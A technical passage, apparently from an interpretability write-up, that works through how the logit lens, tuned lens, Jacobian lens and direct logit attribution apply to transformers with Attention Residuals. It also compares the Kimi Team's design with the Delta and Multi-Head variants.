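| Input to layer 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | A by 0.7 |
| Sum with the output's weights | (0.4, 1.2) | B by 0.8 |

The plain sum is the least useful of these, since after training no part of the network necessarily uses it.

The network actually computes the input to the next sublayer, so decoding it shows what that sublayer receives. But the weights in that sum suit the sublayer's task, which may have little to do with predicting the next token. Successive readings can also change without any new information. If layer 3 gave the embedding a weight of 0.1 and layer 1's write a weight of 0.9, the reading would switch from A to B even if layer 2 had written nothing.

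The sum with the output's weights is the closest match to the original logit lens, because it shows what the model would predict if the output step received only the vectors written so far. For the full version, it requires no later layers, since each score depends on one stored vector and a fixed query. Writing e_i for exp(w_out · RMSNorm(v_i)), where w_out is the output's query, and leaving out the softmax's common divisor, the vector to decode is

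s_l = s_(l−1) + e_l v_l

This is an ordinary running sum to which each write is added once, at a fixed scale. The output step therefore defines a residual stream, although no layer reads from it. Apart from the final scale, the difference between two successive readings is again the contribution of the layer between them.

In the block version, this holds only from one completed block to the next. Within a block, each new write changes the partial sum's score, and so changes the weight of earlier writes in that block. One can accept these changes and use the partial sum's own score, or use the completed block's score, which depends on some later computation.

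No choice of vector helps if the middle layers don't write in the final basis, and AttnRes may give them more freedom to write in other bases. A layer whose output gets a very small weight at the end can write intermediate results in any form that later layers can use, without disturbing the prediction. The lens would miss these results when applied to the running sum above, because they would have little effect on its output.

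### Training a tuned lens or computing a Jacobian

A tuned lens for an AttnRes model would still learn to match the final prediction, but its input could be any of the vectors above. In a pre-norm transformer, later layers can use information from a given position only through the hidden state at that position or through the keys and values that attention computed from earlier states. In an AttnRes model, later sublayers can also read earlier vectors directly, without going through a given sublayer's input. A translator trained on that input could fail to predict the output because the sublayer gave little weight to a vector that later layers retrieve in full.

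The safest option is to give the translator all the stored vectors. It can then learn a separate matrix for each, but the lens grows with the model's depth. The 48-billion-parameter test model had nine blocks, so each translator would need at most ten matrices, including one for the embedding. With the full version, the same model would have 54 sublayer outputs, and each translator would need up to 55 matrices. Summing the vectors with the output's weights keeps the translator at its usual size but hides vectors that matter only to later layers.

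The Jacobian lens also needs derivatives with respect to different vectors. The input x_l to an AttnRes sublayer feeds only that sublayer, so the derivative with respect to x_l lacks the identity term of an additive network and measures only what the sublayer does with its input. To include everything the model has stored, one would average the derivative with respect to each v_i, multiply v_i by the resulting matrix and add the products. The direct route from v_i to the output then contributes a_i times the identity to the derivative, plus a term for how a_i changes with v_i.

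### How the learned weights spread over depth

The Kimi Team published average weights for the model with 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers. Each sublayer usually gives the most weight to the output just before it, so each layer of the trained network still relies mainly on the previous one. A few sublayers draw on much earlier outputs, for example in the fourth layer and, in the block version, in the last two layers.

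The embedding keeps a noticeable weight at all depths, especially in the inputs to attention. MLPs put more weight on recent outputs, while attention sublayers spread their weights more widely. A lens that decoded each sublayer's input would therefore alternate between two kinds of mixture, and its readings could fluctuate even if the prediction was developing smoothly. Because recent outputs dominate, the readings would also reflect the latest output more than what the network has accumulated.

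Some outputs get a high weight whatever the input. The Kimi Team liken them to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention in ordinary transformers regardless of their content. A high weight therefore doesn't by itself show that a layer supplied something specific to the current text. A layer's contribution to the logits also depends on the length and direction of its output, which the weights don't measure.

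The published maps show the weights for the sublayer inputs but not the output weights, which attribution needs. They also average over tokens, which hides how much the weights vary. The Kimi Team analyzed the weights, the sizes of outputs and gradients, and the best shape for the network, but didn't compare lens readings with predictions or attributions with ablations. The results above for both tools therefore rest on algebra alone. A first test could decode two vectors at every block boundary, the sublayer input and the sum formed with the output's weights, and check which gives a prediction closer to the final one.

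### Variants that keep or change the sum

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, bring back the running sum. Each sublayer receives the ordinary hidden state plus a weighted sum of earlier writes:

x_l = h_l + Σ_i α_(i→l) v_i

The sublayer then adds its output to h_l, so the weighted sum affects only the sublayer's input. If the model unembeds h_L as usual, the logit lens and direct logit attribution work exactly as in a pre-norm transformer. Each earlier write reaches a sublayer with a coefficient of 1 + α, so the sublayer can give it up to twice its normal weight but can't remove it.

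Luo and colleagues report that their design reduced perplexity from 17.43 to 16.00 in a 7.6-billion-parameter model, while AttnRes raised it to 18.58. They attribute the increase to AttnRes's weights, which became nearly equal in deep layers of a smaller model. The largest weight there was around 0.2, compared with around 0.6 in their own design.

However, Luo and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of AttnRes, which attends over cumulative hidden states, whereas the Kimi Team's version attends over separate outputs or block sums. Neighbouring cumulative states get similar scores because they share most of their content, which is the problem Luo and colleagues describe. Their results are therefore better evidence about cumulative states than about the original design. They also trained for only 10,000 steps.

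The choice of stored vectors changes the attribution as well. With cumulative states, an early write is part of every later state, so its final coefficient is the sum of all their weights. Applying weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the example's states (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1.5) counts the embedding once, layer 1's write 0.8 times and layer 2's write 0.5 times. A's lead is then

0.15 = 1 (embedding) − 1.6 (layer 1) + 0.75 (layer 2)

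compared with 0.35 when the same weights apply to separate writes. Attribution code therefore has to match the model's implementation, not just its name.

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) computes several softmaxes over depth, each for its own group of coordinates. A write then has several weights instead of one, and unequal weights can change its direction. For example, weights of 0.2 and 0.6 turn the write (1, 0.5) into (0.2, 0.3), which favours B instead of A. Attribution is still exact if we freeze all the weights and apply each to its own coordinates.

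The Kimi Team tried 16 such groups with Block AttnRes, and the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. They conclude that when a layer's output is useful to a later layer, it is mostly useful as a whole. This result favours the single-weight design, in which every write keeps its direction.
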